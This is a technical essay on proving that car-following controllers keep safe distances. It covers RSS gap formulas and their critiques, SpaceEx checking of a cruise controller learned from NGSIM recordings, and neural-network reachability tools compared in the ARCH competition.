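The table gives the centre-to-centre gap in metres that the follower needs at 30 m/s. The lead car also travels at 30 m/s, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Follower brakes now | Coasts until the next decision | Accelerates at 5 m/s² until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 38.75 | 68.75 | 103.75 |
| Reaction time of 0.3 s | 38.75 | 47.75 | 57.2 |
| Lead car can brake at 10 m/s² | 50 | 80 | 115 |
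| Both cars lose 40% of their braking | 61.25 | 91.25 | 147.9 |
| Only the follower loses 40% | 98.75 | 128.75 | 185.4 |
| Vehicle ahead has stopped | 95 | 125 | 160 |

Suppose the follower keeps a gap of 40 m, which satisfies the original brake-now condition, and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The follower brakes at the same instant and still hits it at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Under RSS, the follower would not be to blame for the collision, because the lead car braked harder than the assumed limit.

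In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, an Intel-funded review of RSS, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) doubt that any such limit on braking holds for every car. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 *g* (9.8 m/s²), but owners fit better brakes and tyres. Some tyre and road materials have a friction coefficient above 1, so friction does not limit braking to 1 *g* either.

On a wet road, the required gap depends on whether both cars lose grip. If they lose it equally, both stopping distances grow, and the gap rises by 22.5 m when the follower brakes immediately. If only the follower loses grip, the gap rises by 60 m. Koopman and colleagues describe how this can happen on the same stretch of road, when the lead car brakes on a cleared tyre track and the follower's wheels run slightly to the side, on ice. Worn or overheated brakes also reduce the braking of only one car,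 and in a bend the tyres use some of their grip for steering.

The RSS formula could underestimate the safe following distance when the lead car had weaker brakes than the follower. Suppose the lead car can brake at only 5 m/s² and the follower at 8 m/s², again from 30 m/s. If the follower coasts for a second before braking, it needs 86.25 m to stop and the lead car needs 90 m. Comparing only their stopping positions would let them drive bumper to bumper. In the first second, however, the lead car slows to 25 m/s and the follower gains 2.5 m on it. The follower gains another 4.2 m before their speeds match, so it must start about 6.7 m behind to avoid a collision. Koopman and colleagues found this kind of mid-braking collision in a simulation and added a term to the formula to account for it. The original proof is still valid because it assumes that the front car can brake harder than the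 rear one, but the formula can be unsafe when someone enters a weaker, more realistic figure for a particular lead car.

A car that cuts in can violate the gap condition without anyone braking. Suppose a car moves into the lane 50 m ahead at 30 m/s, just after the follower has decided to coast, and then makes an emergency stop. The follower reacts a second later and hits it at 13.7 m/s (49 km/h). Under RSS, the driver who cut in would be at fault for breaking the rule against reckless cut-ins. A single-lane proof doesn't cover this case, because its model doesn't allow cars to enter the lane.

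A lead car can also swerve out of the lane to avoid a vehicle that has stopped 20 m ahead of it. A follower 70 m behind the lead car then faces a stationary obstacle 90 m away, but needs 95 m to stop even if it brakes at once. Until the swerve, the follower satisfied the condition for coasting behind the lead car.

*Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Li and Sifakis, 2020) avoids most of these assumptions by treating every obstacle as if it were stopped. The follower may continue only while its braking distance fits within the road that is currently free. This rule requires no estimate of the lead car's speed or brakes, and it prevents a collision even if the lead car stops instantly, provided nothing ahead moves towards the follower. The paper also cites a study which found that the gaps required by RSS reduce traffic efficiency. Yet in the example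 here, the paper's rule requires a gap of 95 m, while comparing stopping positions requires 38.75 m.

Two cars approaching each other in one lane need even more room, because RSS adds their stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. If both start at 30 m/s, accelerate at 5 m/s² during a response time of 1 s, and then brake at 5 m/s², they must be at least 310 m apart.

### Assuming too much, assuming too little

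The more a proof assumes about other drivers, the less of real traffic it covers. If it assumes almost nothing, the property may only be provable for a car that hardly moves. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a street lined with parked cars. A child could run out from behind any of them, but if every driver treated this as certain, the street would be in permanent gridlock.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their parameters control this trade-off and want regulators to set them. Regulation would settle who is to blame, but it would not change how hard the car in front can brake. Hasuo quotes one published set of values, with a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. At 30 m/s, these values give a gap of about 70 m, or 2.3 seconds, slightly more than the two-second rule that Koopman and colleagues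 mention as typical of driver-assistance systems.

How safe those 70 m are depends on what the 4 m/s² means. Hasuo describes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so the car can brake harder in an emergency. Koopman and colleagues read it as the least braking the car can be relied on to deliver, with no reserve beyond it. The formula is the same under both readings, so anyone comparing two RSS proofs has to check which one each proof uses.

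Later work tries to shorten the required following distance while keeping the safety proof. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to driver assistance by replacing the braking pattern designed for a robotic driver, and keeps the guarantee when everyone in traffic complies. Hasuo describes an extension that lets the rear car swerve as well as brake, so it needs less distance, but the proof must then cover the neighbouring lane too.

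Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which a driving system is meant to work) into small regions, each with its own limits, instead of looking for one set of values. For two cars at 25 m/s, the required distances in their table range from 1.4 m, for a follower with excellent brakes behind a car with very poor ones, to 727 m, for a follower on ice behind a car whose braking has no assumed limit. With good brakes on both cars, the distance is 40.5 m. Using a single worst case would require 727 m even in dry summer weather.

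The proof remains exact within each region, but it is uncertain whether the car has picked the right region. Koopman and colleagues propose choosing the region by weighing evidence such as temperature, recent rain and maps, so that a car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather switches to its ice settings before it detects any ice. If the car meets ice during an emergency stop while still using its dry-road settings, the dry-road proof no longer applies.

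## Checking a cruise controller learned as an automaton

A formula for the required gap only helps if someone can show that the learned controller keeps that gap. This is easier when the controller consists of a few readable equations and explicit rules for switching between them, because a verification tool can take these as input. In *MOHA* (multi-mode hybrid automaton), Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) learned such a controller from recordings of human drivers. They then checked it with SpaceEx, a program that computes reachable sets for hybrid automata. The constants in the earlier Helly example come from this study.

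### From recordings to modes

The recordings come from NGSIM, a public dataset that gives the position of every vehicle on stretches of two American highways, ten times a second. Each pair of successive cars in a lane provides three numbers at each time step: the lead car's speed minus the follower's, the gap, and the follower's speed. The controller has to reproduce the follower's acceleration.

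K-means clustering first places a chosen number of centres among the data so that each recorded moment of driving lies close to one of them. Each moment then gets the letter of its nearest centre. Lin's doctoral thesis *Intelligent control systems* (2019), which covers both studies, lists the ten centres for a 15-minute recording from Interstate 80. Dividing the gap by the follower's speed gives the time headway, which is how long the follower would take to reach the lead car's present position.

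| Symbol | Lead car's speed minus follower's (m/s) | Gap (m) | Follower's speed (m/s) | Time headway (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.79 | 57.87 | 13.69 | 4.2 |
| b | 3.02 | 36.13 | 10.54 | 3.4 |
| c | −2.88 | 15.63 | 7.74 | 2.0 |
| d | 4.82 | 15.55 | 5.94 | 2.6 |
| e | −3.12 | 204.18 | 19.41 | 10.5 |
| f | −0.98 | 96.09 | 17.25 | 5.6 |
| g | −9.67 | 39.74 | 12.99 | 3.1 |
| h | 2.52 | 24.00 | 8.38 | 2.9 |
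| i | −7.02 | 24.47 | 10.10 | 2.4 |
| j | 0.12 | 10.13 | 4.12 | 2.5 |

The letter changes only occasionally, so a long recording shrinks to a short string of letters, each with the time since the previous change. In one of Lin's examples, which uses speed alone, 275 samples become five letters. The times matter because gentle and hard braking can produce the same letters at different intervals.

A learning algorithm called RTI+ turns these strings into a timed automaton, a set of states with transitions that depend on the next letter and on how long it took to arrive. RTI+ starts with a tree that has a separate branch for every string in the data. It merges two states if the driving that follows them is statistically alike, and it splits a transition if early and late arrivals lead to significantly different driving. The automaton learned from the Interstate 80 recording has 34 states. In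 one of its splits, the lead car has pulled away (h) and the follower then starts closing in fast (i). The automaton moves to one state if the follower starts closing in within 3.7 seconds and to another if it takes longer.

Fitting a separate equation to each of 34 states would leave little data for some of them. The method therefore finds short sequences of states that recur across many drivers, groups similar sequences, and assigns each state to a group by majority vote. Lin interprets three of the six resulting groups as steady following at short, medium and long distance, two as transitions between these, and the last as a remainder of infrequent states. Each group becomes a mode of the controller, and a search algorithm fits the constants of a Helly law to the data from that mode.

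The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on an ordinary processor, nearly all of it spent fitting the constants. On test recordings, the controller's error in predicting the driver's next acceleration was 3 to 13 percent lower than that of a single Helly law, but was still 0.9 to 1.6 m/s², which is large compared with the gentle accelerations of ordinary following. Lin, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their design had no safety guarantee, since it might have learned from poor drivers, and proposed model checking as the remedy.

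### Translating the automaton exactly

SpaceEx accepts models whose equations within each mode are affine, meaning that every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant and, if needed, an unknown input within fixed bounds. The Helly law has this form, and the lead car's acceleration can serve as the unknown input. The conditions for switching modes must be linear inequalities, and "nearest to centre c" does not look like one because it compares squared distances.

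It becomes linear after a line of algebra. A state *x* is at least as close to centre *m*ᵢ as to centre *m*ⱼ when

‖*x* − *m*ᵢ‖² ≤ ‖*x* − *m*ⱼ‖².

Expanding both sides produces the term ‖*x*‖² on each. The two cancel, which leaves

2(*m*ⱼ − *m*ᵢ) · *x* ≤ ‖*m*ⱼ‖² − ‖*m*ᵢ‖².

The centres are fixed numbers, so this is linear in *x*, and the boundary between two centres is a flat plane halfway between them. For centres c and d in the table, the condition for being closer to c is

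15.40(*v*_l − *v*_f) − 0.16*g* − 3.60*v*_f ≤ −12.18.

At a gap of 15.6 m and a speed of 7 m/s, for example, the boundary lies where the lead car is pulling away at about 1 m/s. The region for each letter is the set of states that satisfy nine such inequalities, one for each of the other centres. This division of space, called a Voronoi diagram, reproduces the nearest-centre rule exactly.

The automaton also lacks any transition that did not occur in the recordings. A verifier checks everything the lead car might do, so it soon reaches a state and a letter for which the automaton has no next state. Lin and colleagues add the missing transitions and send them all to the initial state, which implies nothing about what happened before. They only need to do this for letters whose regions adjoin, because they assume that gaps and speeds change continuously and so cannot jump across a region. This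 makes the model complete, but in the situations furthest from the data, the next state comes from the engineers' convention rather than from a driver's example.

Lin and colleagues' translation program, MO2SX, writes a SpaceEx model of about 1,500 lines. It preserves the regions exactly but not the controller. The Helly law in the original controller includes a reaction time, but SpaceEx cannot refer to earlier values of a variable, so they dropped the delay and checked a version that reacts instantly.

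### What SpaceEx computes

SpaceEx computes the reachable set one mode at a time. It follows the current mode's equations, finds the part of the set that meets a switching condition, and continues from there with the next mode's equations.

SpaceEx describes each set by a support function, which gives the furthest extent of the set in any chosen direction. *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission*, which used SpaceEx on a docking problem, points out that the necessary operations then require little computation. For instance, the program only has to add two extents to include the effect of an unknown input.

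Within a mode, SpaceEx computes each later set of reachable states from the original set, which avoids much of the error that a simpler method would accumulate. The simpler method would enlarge the set a little at every step, to be sure of containing all reachable states, and start the next step from the enlarged set. Its errors would build up as they did with the one-second steps in the braking example. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes SpaceEx's approach as a "lazy" representation and says that it can handle quite large systems. According to Lin, SpaceEx can follow a linear system with 200 variables through 1,000 steps in under two minutes.

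A car-following model needs only two positions, two speeds and perhaps a clock, so its size is not a problem. Switching between modes is harder to handle, because each switch can enlarge the reachable set again and start a new branch of the search. *Parallel Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems* (2016) describes SpaceEx's methods as semi-decision procedures, which may never reach an answer. In practice, users limit the running time or the number of states.

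### The verdicts

Lin and colleagues checked the controller over two speed ranges. In the highway range, both cars start at 22 to 33 m/s, and the lead car never drops below 22 m/s. In the urban range, both start at 3 to 22 m/s, and the lead car never drops below 3 m/s. The initial gap is 150 m, which the researchers give as the maximum range of the car's radar. The follower can brake at up to 4 m/s² and accelerate at up to 6 m/s².

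The purely learned controller failed the check in both ranges. Lin and colleagues publish no run that ends in a crash, and an overlap between over-approximated sets would only mean that the controller was not shown safe. However, the version with a single Helly law does crash in both ranges. The crash worked out earlier lies in the highway range. In the urban range, solving the equations with the printed constants shows that a follower starting at 22 m/s behind a car holding 3 m/s hits it after 8.7 seconds, at a closing speed of 14.7 m/s (53 km/h). For the version with several modes, nobody has published either a crash or the constants needed to compute one.

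Lin and colleagues then added an automatic braking state. Whenever the gap falls below a threshold, the follower brakes at 4 m/s², whatever the learned controller commands. They tried two thresholds:

- The headway rule brakes when the gap is less than *v*_f × *t*, for a chosen time *t*.
- The braking-distance rule should brake when the gap is less than *v*_f²/(2 × 4). SpaceEx cannot handle the square, so Lin and colleagues replaced it with *v*_f × *v*_max/(2 × 4), where *v*_max is the top speed of the range. This is never smaller than the true braking distance.

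After this replacement, the second rule is also a headway rule, with a minimum of *v*_max/8 seconds, which is 4.1 seconds in the highway range and 2.75 seconds in the urban one. At 22 m/s on the highway, the required gap is therefore 91 m, although the car could stop in 60.5 m.

With either rule, every controller they checked passed in both ranges. These were the learned controller with one mode and with several, a conventional feedback controller that aims for a gap of 20 m plus the distance travelled in one second, and a "random follower" that may choose any acceleration within its limits at any moment.

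### Where the guarantee comes from

The random follower can do anything any other controller can, so a proof that it is safe applies to all of them. That proof succeeds, so the braking rule alone keeps the car safe in this model, and the learned part affects only the driving style.

For the highway range, one can confirm this without SpaceEx. Suppose the follower brakes from speed *v*_f behind a car travelling at 22 m/s. Until it has slowed to 22 m/s itself, it closes the gap by

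(*v*_f − 22)²/8 metres.

As in the earlier braking proof, the margin is the gap minus this distance, and it cannot fall while the automatic brake is on. The distance shrinks at a rate of *v*_f − 22, and the gap shrinks no faster, because the lead car never travels below 22 m/s. Before the brake comes on, a two-second rule keeps the gap at 44 m or more for every speed from 22 m/s upwards, and the distance never exceeds 11²/8, or about 15 m. The margin is therefore always positive. Below 22 m/s the follower cannot close in, so the cars never collide.

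This argument does not depend on any property of the learned controller. It also removes a restriction in the original check, where the lead car may hold its speed or brake but never accelerate. That check therefore excludes a driver who brakes, speeds up and brakes again, while this argument requires only the minimum speed of 22 m/s. Lin's thesis restricts the urban lead car further, to a constant speed, although the preprint lets it brake at up to 4 m/s².

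Engineers used the same design before anyone applied it to learned controllers. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a hand-written cruise control that its designers had proved safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera. While the following car is at a safe distance, its acceleration may take any value within the car's limits.

This weakens one of Lin and colleagues' conclusions, that their results favor readable, logic-based models over black boxes such as neural networks. They compared how closely a neural network and their controller resembled human driving, but never ran the network through SpaceEx. Yet the random follower's result already covers that network, provided the network has the same braking rule and its commands stay within the same limits. They needed a readable controller only for the check without the braking rule, and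 their controller failed that check.

A readable controller might still pass with a shorter headway than the random follower needs, because its own control law slows it down as it approaches a slower car. The learned part would then contribute to the guarantee. Lin and colleagues did not look for the shortest headway at which each controller passes.

### How much headway is enough

They give a two-second headway as an example for highway driving. At 33 m/s this is 66 m, far more than the 15 m required in the highway range. Any headway above 0.46 seconds would meet this requirement, because the model treats the cars as points and lets the follower brake without delay. Allowing 5 m for the length of a car raises the minimum to 0.61 seconds.

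The requirement is this low because the lead car never travels below 22 m/s. The highway model does not include stopped vehicles, such as the last car in a traffic jam. A follower travelling at 33 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 136 m to stop. If it starts to brake 66 m behind a stopped vehicle, it hits that vehicle at 23.7 m/s (85 km/h). At this deceleration, a two-second headway is enough to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle only at speeds up to 16 m/s (58 km/h).

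In the urban range, a two-second headway is slightly too short even when the lead car is moving. A follower at 22 m/s behind a car at 3 m/s closes the gap by 19²/8, or 45.1 m, before their speeds match, but a two-second headway is only 44 m. A random follower could therefore hit the lead car at a closing speed of 3 m/s, so the controller can pass verification only if the headway is at least 2.05 seconds. The preprint states neither the headway for the urban range nor how many seconds of driving SpaceEx covered.

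The only plot of reachable states that Lin and colleagues published suggests that they used a headway of more than two seconds. It shows the single-mode controller in the highway range, and according to the caption, automatic braking starts after about five seconds. The cars can close at no more than 11 m/s, so the gap is then still at least 95 m. A two-second rule would not brake until the gap fell to 66 m, and braking at 95 m or more requires a headway of at least about 2.9 seconds. If the urban check also used three seconds, the gap at 22 m/s was 66 m and the passing verdict is correct.

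But requiring a longer headway interferes more with the learned driving. None of the ten centres in the table has a headway below two seconds, but five are below three, so a three-second rule would trigger braking during much of the close following that the controller had learned to imitate. The braking-distance rule for the highway would trigger braking at seven of the ten. Lin and colleagues advise against that rule because its large gaps lead to poor car-following and traffic jams.

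### Likeness to human driving

Lin and colleagues measured likeness using the whole-episode comparison described earlier, with and without the braking rule. They also measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which averaged 0.0574 m/s³ for the human drivers.

| Controller | Error without rule (m/s) | Error with rule (m/s) | Jerk without rule (m/s³) | Jerk with rule (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
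| Learned, several modes | 0.1083 | 0.1037 | 0.0037 | 0.0373 |
| Learned, single mode | 0.1124 | 0.1089 | 0.0029 | 0.0323 |
| Conventional feedback | 0.1387 | 0.1391 | 0.0438 | 0.0380 |
| Neural network | 0.3451 | 0.2411 | 0.0047 | 0.0359 |

Adding the rule made both learned controllers slightly more human-like over whole runs. The neural network improved more, probably because the rule limits how close its accumulated errors can bring it to the lead car. On single-step predictions, however, the rule increased the multi-mode controller's error by about 4 percent, from 0.0316 to 0.0329.

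The multi-mode controller's average jerk rose tenfold, which Lin and colleagues treat as a sign of sudden braking, although it is still below the human drivers' average. The average is a poor guide to comfort here because a few moments of sudden braking hardly change it over a long run. If the automatic brake takes the car from steady speed to full braking within a tenth of a second, the jerk at that moment is 40 m/s³, which passengers would certainly feel.

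The table also suggests that the automaton itself adds little accuracy. The controller, with its letters, states and several modes, has an error only 4 percent lower than that of a single Helly law, which has four constants and fits on one line.

### Speeds outside the recordings

Judged by speed, the highway range is the test of generalisation. Lin and colleagues describe the urban range that way because the recordings come from highways. But the Interstate 80 recordings cover a period when congestion was building up, and the ten centres have follower speeds of 4.1 to 19.4 m/s, all within the urban range and below the slowest starting speed in the highway range.

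The nearest-centre rule returns a letter however far away the nearest centre is. A follower travelling at 33 m/s, 66 m behind a car at the same speed, gets the letter a, whose centre has a speed of 13.7 m/s. The controller therefore treats motorway driving at 119 km/h like traffic at 49 km/h, so its failure in the highway range is weak evidence of how well it learned from its drivers. The urban range is a fairer test, and the single-mode crash there shows that the controller can be dangerous even at familiar speeds.

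### Later work and other readable controllers

*Safety Verification of a Data-driven Adaptive Cruise Controller* (Lin, Verwer and Dolan, 2020), the conference version of the study, reports the same outcome. Lin acknowledges in the thesis that the process that produced the safe controller was not fully automatic. The braking rule was not learned, and Lin proposes a loop in which the verifier returns counterexamples and the learning algorithm uses them to correct the controller.

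Such a loop needs real counterexamples, which over-approximated sets do not provide. The standard technique of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) addresses this by checking a coarse model first, testing whether an apparent violation can really happen, and adding detail to the model if it cannot. *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (2025) applies CEGAR to the class of models that SpaceEx accepts. This helps with checking, but someone still has to devise a way for the learner to use a crash that no human driver demonstrated.

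The translation would also work for other kinds of learned controller. A decision tree that compares one quantity with a threshold at each branch divides the states into boxes, whose sides are linear conditions. A short program with linear tests also divides the states into regions with linear boundaries. Each region becomes a mode, so for a tree with thousands of leaves, the verifier would have to handle thousands of modes and the switches between them.

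The equation inside each region must also be one that SpaceEx can handle. Lin fitted the modes with a second car-following law, the Intelligent Driver Model, but SpaceEx could not accept it because it contains a fourth power of the speed and divides by the gap. Its acceleration error was lower than the Helly law's in four of six recordings, but by less than 3 percent, so choosing an equation that SpaceEx could handle reduced accuracy very little for this task.

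*Formal synthesis of analytic controllers* (Verdier, 2020) uses an evolutionary search to find controllers written as explicit formulas. Formal synthesis starts from the property to be guaranteed and looks for a controller that satisfies it, so it needs no human driver to imitate.

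## Checking a neural network by computing every reachable state

SpaceEx could check the learned cruise controller because that controller consisted of linear laws and a manageable number of switching rules. A neural network has no short list of modes to translate, so tools for checking networks in the closed loop use the weights directly to bound the commands that the network can issue from a whole set of states. Since 2019, developers have run these tools on shared problems in a yearly friendly competition at ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results.

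### One control period at a time

The controller reads the state at fixed intervals, say every 0.1 seconds, and the car holds the commanded acceleration until the next reading. The computation goes through the same periods:

1. Take the set of permitted starting states, for example every gap from 79 to 100 m combined with every speed from 30 to 30.2 m/s.
2. Compute an interval that contains every command the network can produce from any state in the set.
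3. Push the set through the equations of motion for 0.1 seconds, allowing any command in that interval. This produces one set for the end of the period and a larger one for all the moments on the way there.
4. Check whether the larger set overlaps the collision set. If it does, stop and return "not shown safe".
5. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the set for the end of the period.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) call a controller certified safe up to a horizon if no overlap occurs in any period before that horizon. Steps 2 and 3 may both over-approximate.

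### Bounding the network's output

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. The most common such function is ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Interval arithmetic is the method of bounding the output that takes the least computation. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, but loses track of how the neurons depend on each other. Suppose a network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, two neurons that both compute ReLU(*x*), and an output that subtracts one neuron from the other. The true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so its bounds include the impossible case where one is 1 and the other is 0, and the resulting range is −1 to 1.

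Linear bounds keep part of the dependence by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines in *x*. On this range, ReLU(*x*) never exceeds (*x* + 1)/2, the line through its two end points, and never falls below *x*/2. The difference between the neurons is therefore at most

(*x* + 1)/2 − *x*/2 = ½,

and by the same argument at least −½. The range is now half as wide. This depends on the choice of the lower line. The lines 0 and *x* are also valid lower bounds for ReLU, but either one gives −1 to 1 again. Some tools, including CROWN-Reach from the University of Illinois, search for good slopes automatically.

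Splitting the input range makes the bounds tighter still. For *x* from −1 to 0, both neurons output 0. For *x* from 0 to 1, both output *x*, and the linear bounds cancel, so two pieces are enough for linear bounds to give the true answer. Interval arithmetic gains much less from splitting. Even with the range from 0 to 1 cut into ten pieces, it returns −0.1 to 0.1.

### Why exact checking can take exponentially long

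A ReLU neuron is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its input sum. Once we fix the pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a single linear formula, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can quickly determine whether any input with that pattern gives a forbidden output. But *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

Sasaki and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and others that deciding whether a network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer. Here, the pattern of neurons serves as that proof. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be rewritten as this one, so a method that was fast on every network would also solve all of those problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

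It is enough to rewrite one problem already known to be NP-complete. Satisfiability asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every clause of a formula true, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". A small ReLU network can encode this question:

- Each variable becomes an input *x* between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
- For each clause, the network adds up its terms (*x* for A, 1 − *x* for "not B") to get a sum *s*, and subtracts ReLU(1 − *s*) from the output. This penalty is zero only if *s* is at least 1.
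- For each variable, it also subtracts *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1). This equals the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*, so it is zero only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1.

The output is never above 0, and it can reach 0 only if some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause. An algorithm that could always decide quickly whether such a network can output 0 could therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

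This is a worst-case result, and cruise controllers are not trained to encode logic puzzles. Over a small set of states, many neurons stay on or stay off, which rules out most of the on/off patterns. Interval and linear bounds avoid the search but give a looser answer. Splitting brings back part of the search because every cut multiplies the number of pieces to check.

### How looseness accumulates

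Suppose a follower's speed differs from its target by *e*, which lies between −1 and 1 m/s, and the controller commands an acceleration of −*e* m/s². The network ReLU(−*e*) − ReLU(*e*) computes exactly this. The controller holds each command for 0.1 seconds, which shrinks the difference to 0.9 times its previous value, so after 50 decisions, or five seconds, the difference is at most about 0.005 m/s.

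Interval arithmetic keeps the ranges of *e* and the command, both −1 to 1, but not the fact that they always have opposite signs. The calculation therefore includes a car that is already 1 m/s too fast and accelerates further, so the range grows to ±1.1 m/s after one decision, ±1.21 m/s after two and ±117 m/s after 50. Linear bounds place the command within half a unit of −*e*, so the range shrinks by 5 percent per decision instead. After 50 decisions it is ±0.08 m/s, which is about fifteen times the true value but still usable for a proof.

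The equations of motion also make the computed set of reachable states too large. A square turned by 45 degrees fits only into an upright square with sides at least 1.41 times as long. Eight such turns bring the original square back to where it started, but if we replace it with the enclosing upright square after each turn, the final sides are 16 times too long. This wrapping effect makes long horizons hard to verify. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* that long horizons require very precise approximations.

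Frequent decisions probably have a similar effect. One ARCH benchmark, in which a cart balances a pole, runs for ten seconds with a decision every 0.02 seconds, so the computation passes through the network 500 times. Most tools fail on it, and Sasaki and colleagues think this is because the control steps are so frequent. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, succeeded only after its developers narrowed the range of starting states to 40 percent of its original width in every dimension.

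### The ARCH cruise-control benchmark

The competition's car-following problem has six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The acceleration approaches the commanded value with a lag of about half a second, and air drag slows both cars slightly. The controller is a ReLU network with five layers of 20 neurons and about 1,800 weights and constants. Its inputs are the set speed of 30 m/s, a desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the follower's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. Sasaki and colleagues describe it as using model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short plan of future actions, so it does not copy a human driver.

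The follower starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the lead car at 32 to 32.2 m/s, with 79 to 100 m between them. The lead car then receives a constant acceleration command of −2 m/s². The requirement is stricter than avoiding a collision. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay at least 10 m plus the distance the follower travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, or 52 m at 30 m/s.

Every tool in the table proved the property. The 2025 times come from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, and the 2022 times come from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2022), *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*.

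| Tool | Year | Time (s) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| immrax | 2026 | 0.12 | Assumes that the network reacts continuously |
| JuliaReach | 2026 | 0.49 | Shared server |
| CROWN-Reach | 2026 | 2.92 | Shared server |
| CORA | 2026 | 3.18 | Shared server |
| NNV | 2025 | 26.75 | Same server type as in 2026 |
| POLAR | 2022 | 1.9 | Developers' own computer |

The immrax proof applies to a different system, because the tool cannot yet model a command that stays fixed for 0.1 seconds. This difference can change the verdict. On a pendulum benchmark, three other tools proved that a controller meets its specification with periodic readings, while immrax found that the same controller violates it with continuous readings.

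The proofs cover only a narrow range of starting conditions and a single fixed manoeuvre by the lead car. Each car's starting speed varies by 0.2 m/s, compared with 11 m/s in the highway check with SpaceEx.

The property is also easy to satisfy. Even a follower that ignores the lead car and holds 30.2 m/s passes. From the least favourable start, the benchmark's equations put it about 67 m behind the lead car after five seconds, when the property requires a gap of only 52.3 m. If both cars carry on in the same way, it hits the lead car about five seconds later at a closing speed of 18 m/s (65 km/h). The benchmark works well for comparing tools, but a pass is weak evidence that the controller can handle a braking car.

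### What the main tools accept and where they fail

The tools differ mainly in how they represent a set of states. A zonotope is the set of all points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. With one vector along each axis, it is an ordinary box. Tilted vectors can represent relationships between variables, such as faster cars in the set having smaller gaps.

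NNV, developed at Vanderbilt University, uses star sets, which add linear constraints on the factors. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of factors, so the set can be curved. POLAR uses Taylor models, which express each later state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval for the error. An ordinary Taylor polynomial can't handle ReLU's kink at zero, so POLAR fits a different kind of polynomial there.

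Verisig uses the fact that the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLU, satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Its original version relies on this to turn the network into a hybrid automaton, which an existing reachability tool can process together with a model of the car.

| Tool | Networks it accepts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | Feed-forward and convolutional | Too loose on several benchmarks; needs many splits and much memory |
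| Verisig 2.0 | Sigmoid and tanh only | Cannot take ReLU networks such as the cruise controller; loose or incomplete with many state variables |
| POLAR | Feed-forward, including ReLU | Could not model a benchmark that switches between nine networks; spacecraft docking unresolved |
| CORA | ReLU, sigmoid and tanh | Set grows out of control in spacecraft docking; one double-pendulum controller unresolved |

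Some of these entries come from tests run by developers of competing tools. *POLAR* (2021), which introduced the tool of that name, found that Verisig 2.0 often computed nearly the same sets as POLAR but took much longer, and that NNV ran out of memory on some problems on a computer with 8 GB. The poor results for Verisig on larger systems come from *POLAR-Express* (2023), which describes a successor to POLAR.

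*POLAR-Express* also reports soundness problems in CORA on two benchmarks. Unsoundness is more serious than slowness, because an unsound tool may return "safe" for a system that crashes. The finding concerns the 2023 version of CORA and comes from the paper for a competing tool, but it is still a reason to check important results with a second tool built on different code, as has been done for the cruise-control proof.

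These tools can often show that a controller is unsafe. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the property, CORA repeats the reachability computation for that run alone, which produces a set small enough that it can lie entirely outside the safe region. If it does, this proves the violation, even allowing for rounding errors in the simulation.

### Cloned and reinforcement-learned networks

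The verifier needs the network's weights, the equations of motion, the allowed starting states and the set of unsafe states. It doesn't use the training data or the reward, so the procedure is the same for a network trained to imitate a driver and one trained by reinforcement learning.

The ARCH benchmarks include controllers trained by behaviour cloning, for the pendulums and a simple aircraft model, and by reinforcement learning, for spacecraft docking and robot navigation. Sasaki and colleagues mention no network trained on human driving. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the cloned controller for the single pendulum, and all three found runs in which the aircraft leaves its safe region under the cloned controller.

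Training still affects how hard a network is to check. The navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust to small changes in the input. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. A developer who intends to verify a cloned driving controller therefore has good reason to choose a training method that makes verification easier.

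### How large a system the tools can handle

The networks in the 2026 competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the systems have at most twelve state variables. Tools that check a network in isolation, without modeling the car or aircraft it controls, can handle larger networks. Networks that steer from camera images are larger still, and verifying them requires other methods to bound the images.

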